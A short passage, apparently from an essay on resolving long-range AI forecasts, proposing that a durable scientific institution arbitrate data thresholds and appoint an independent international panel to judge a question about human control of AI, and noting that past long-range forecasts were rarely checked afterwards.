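An institution likely to last, such as a national academy of sciences or a statistical society, would be a safer choice, with a named substitute in case it closes. For the thresholds, it would only have to look up the named data sets and apply the rules for missing and revised figures. For the separate question about human control, it would appoint the panel, with members from several countries. No panel member should work for an AI company or a government's AI programme, since they would partly be judging their own work. The institution should also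 be paid in advance. Muehlhauser found that even for the best-known long-range studies, nobody connected with the original work seems to have checked the forecasts later.
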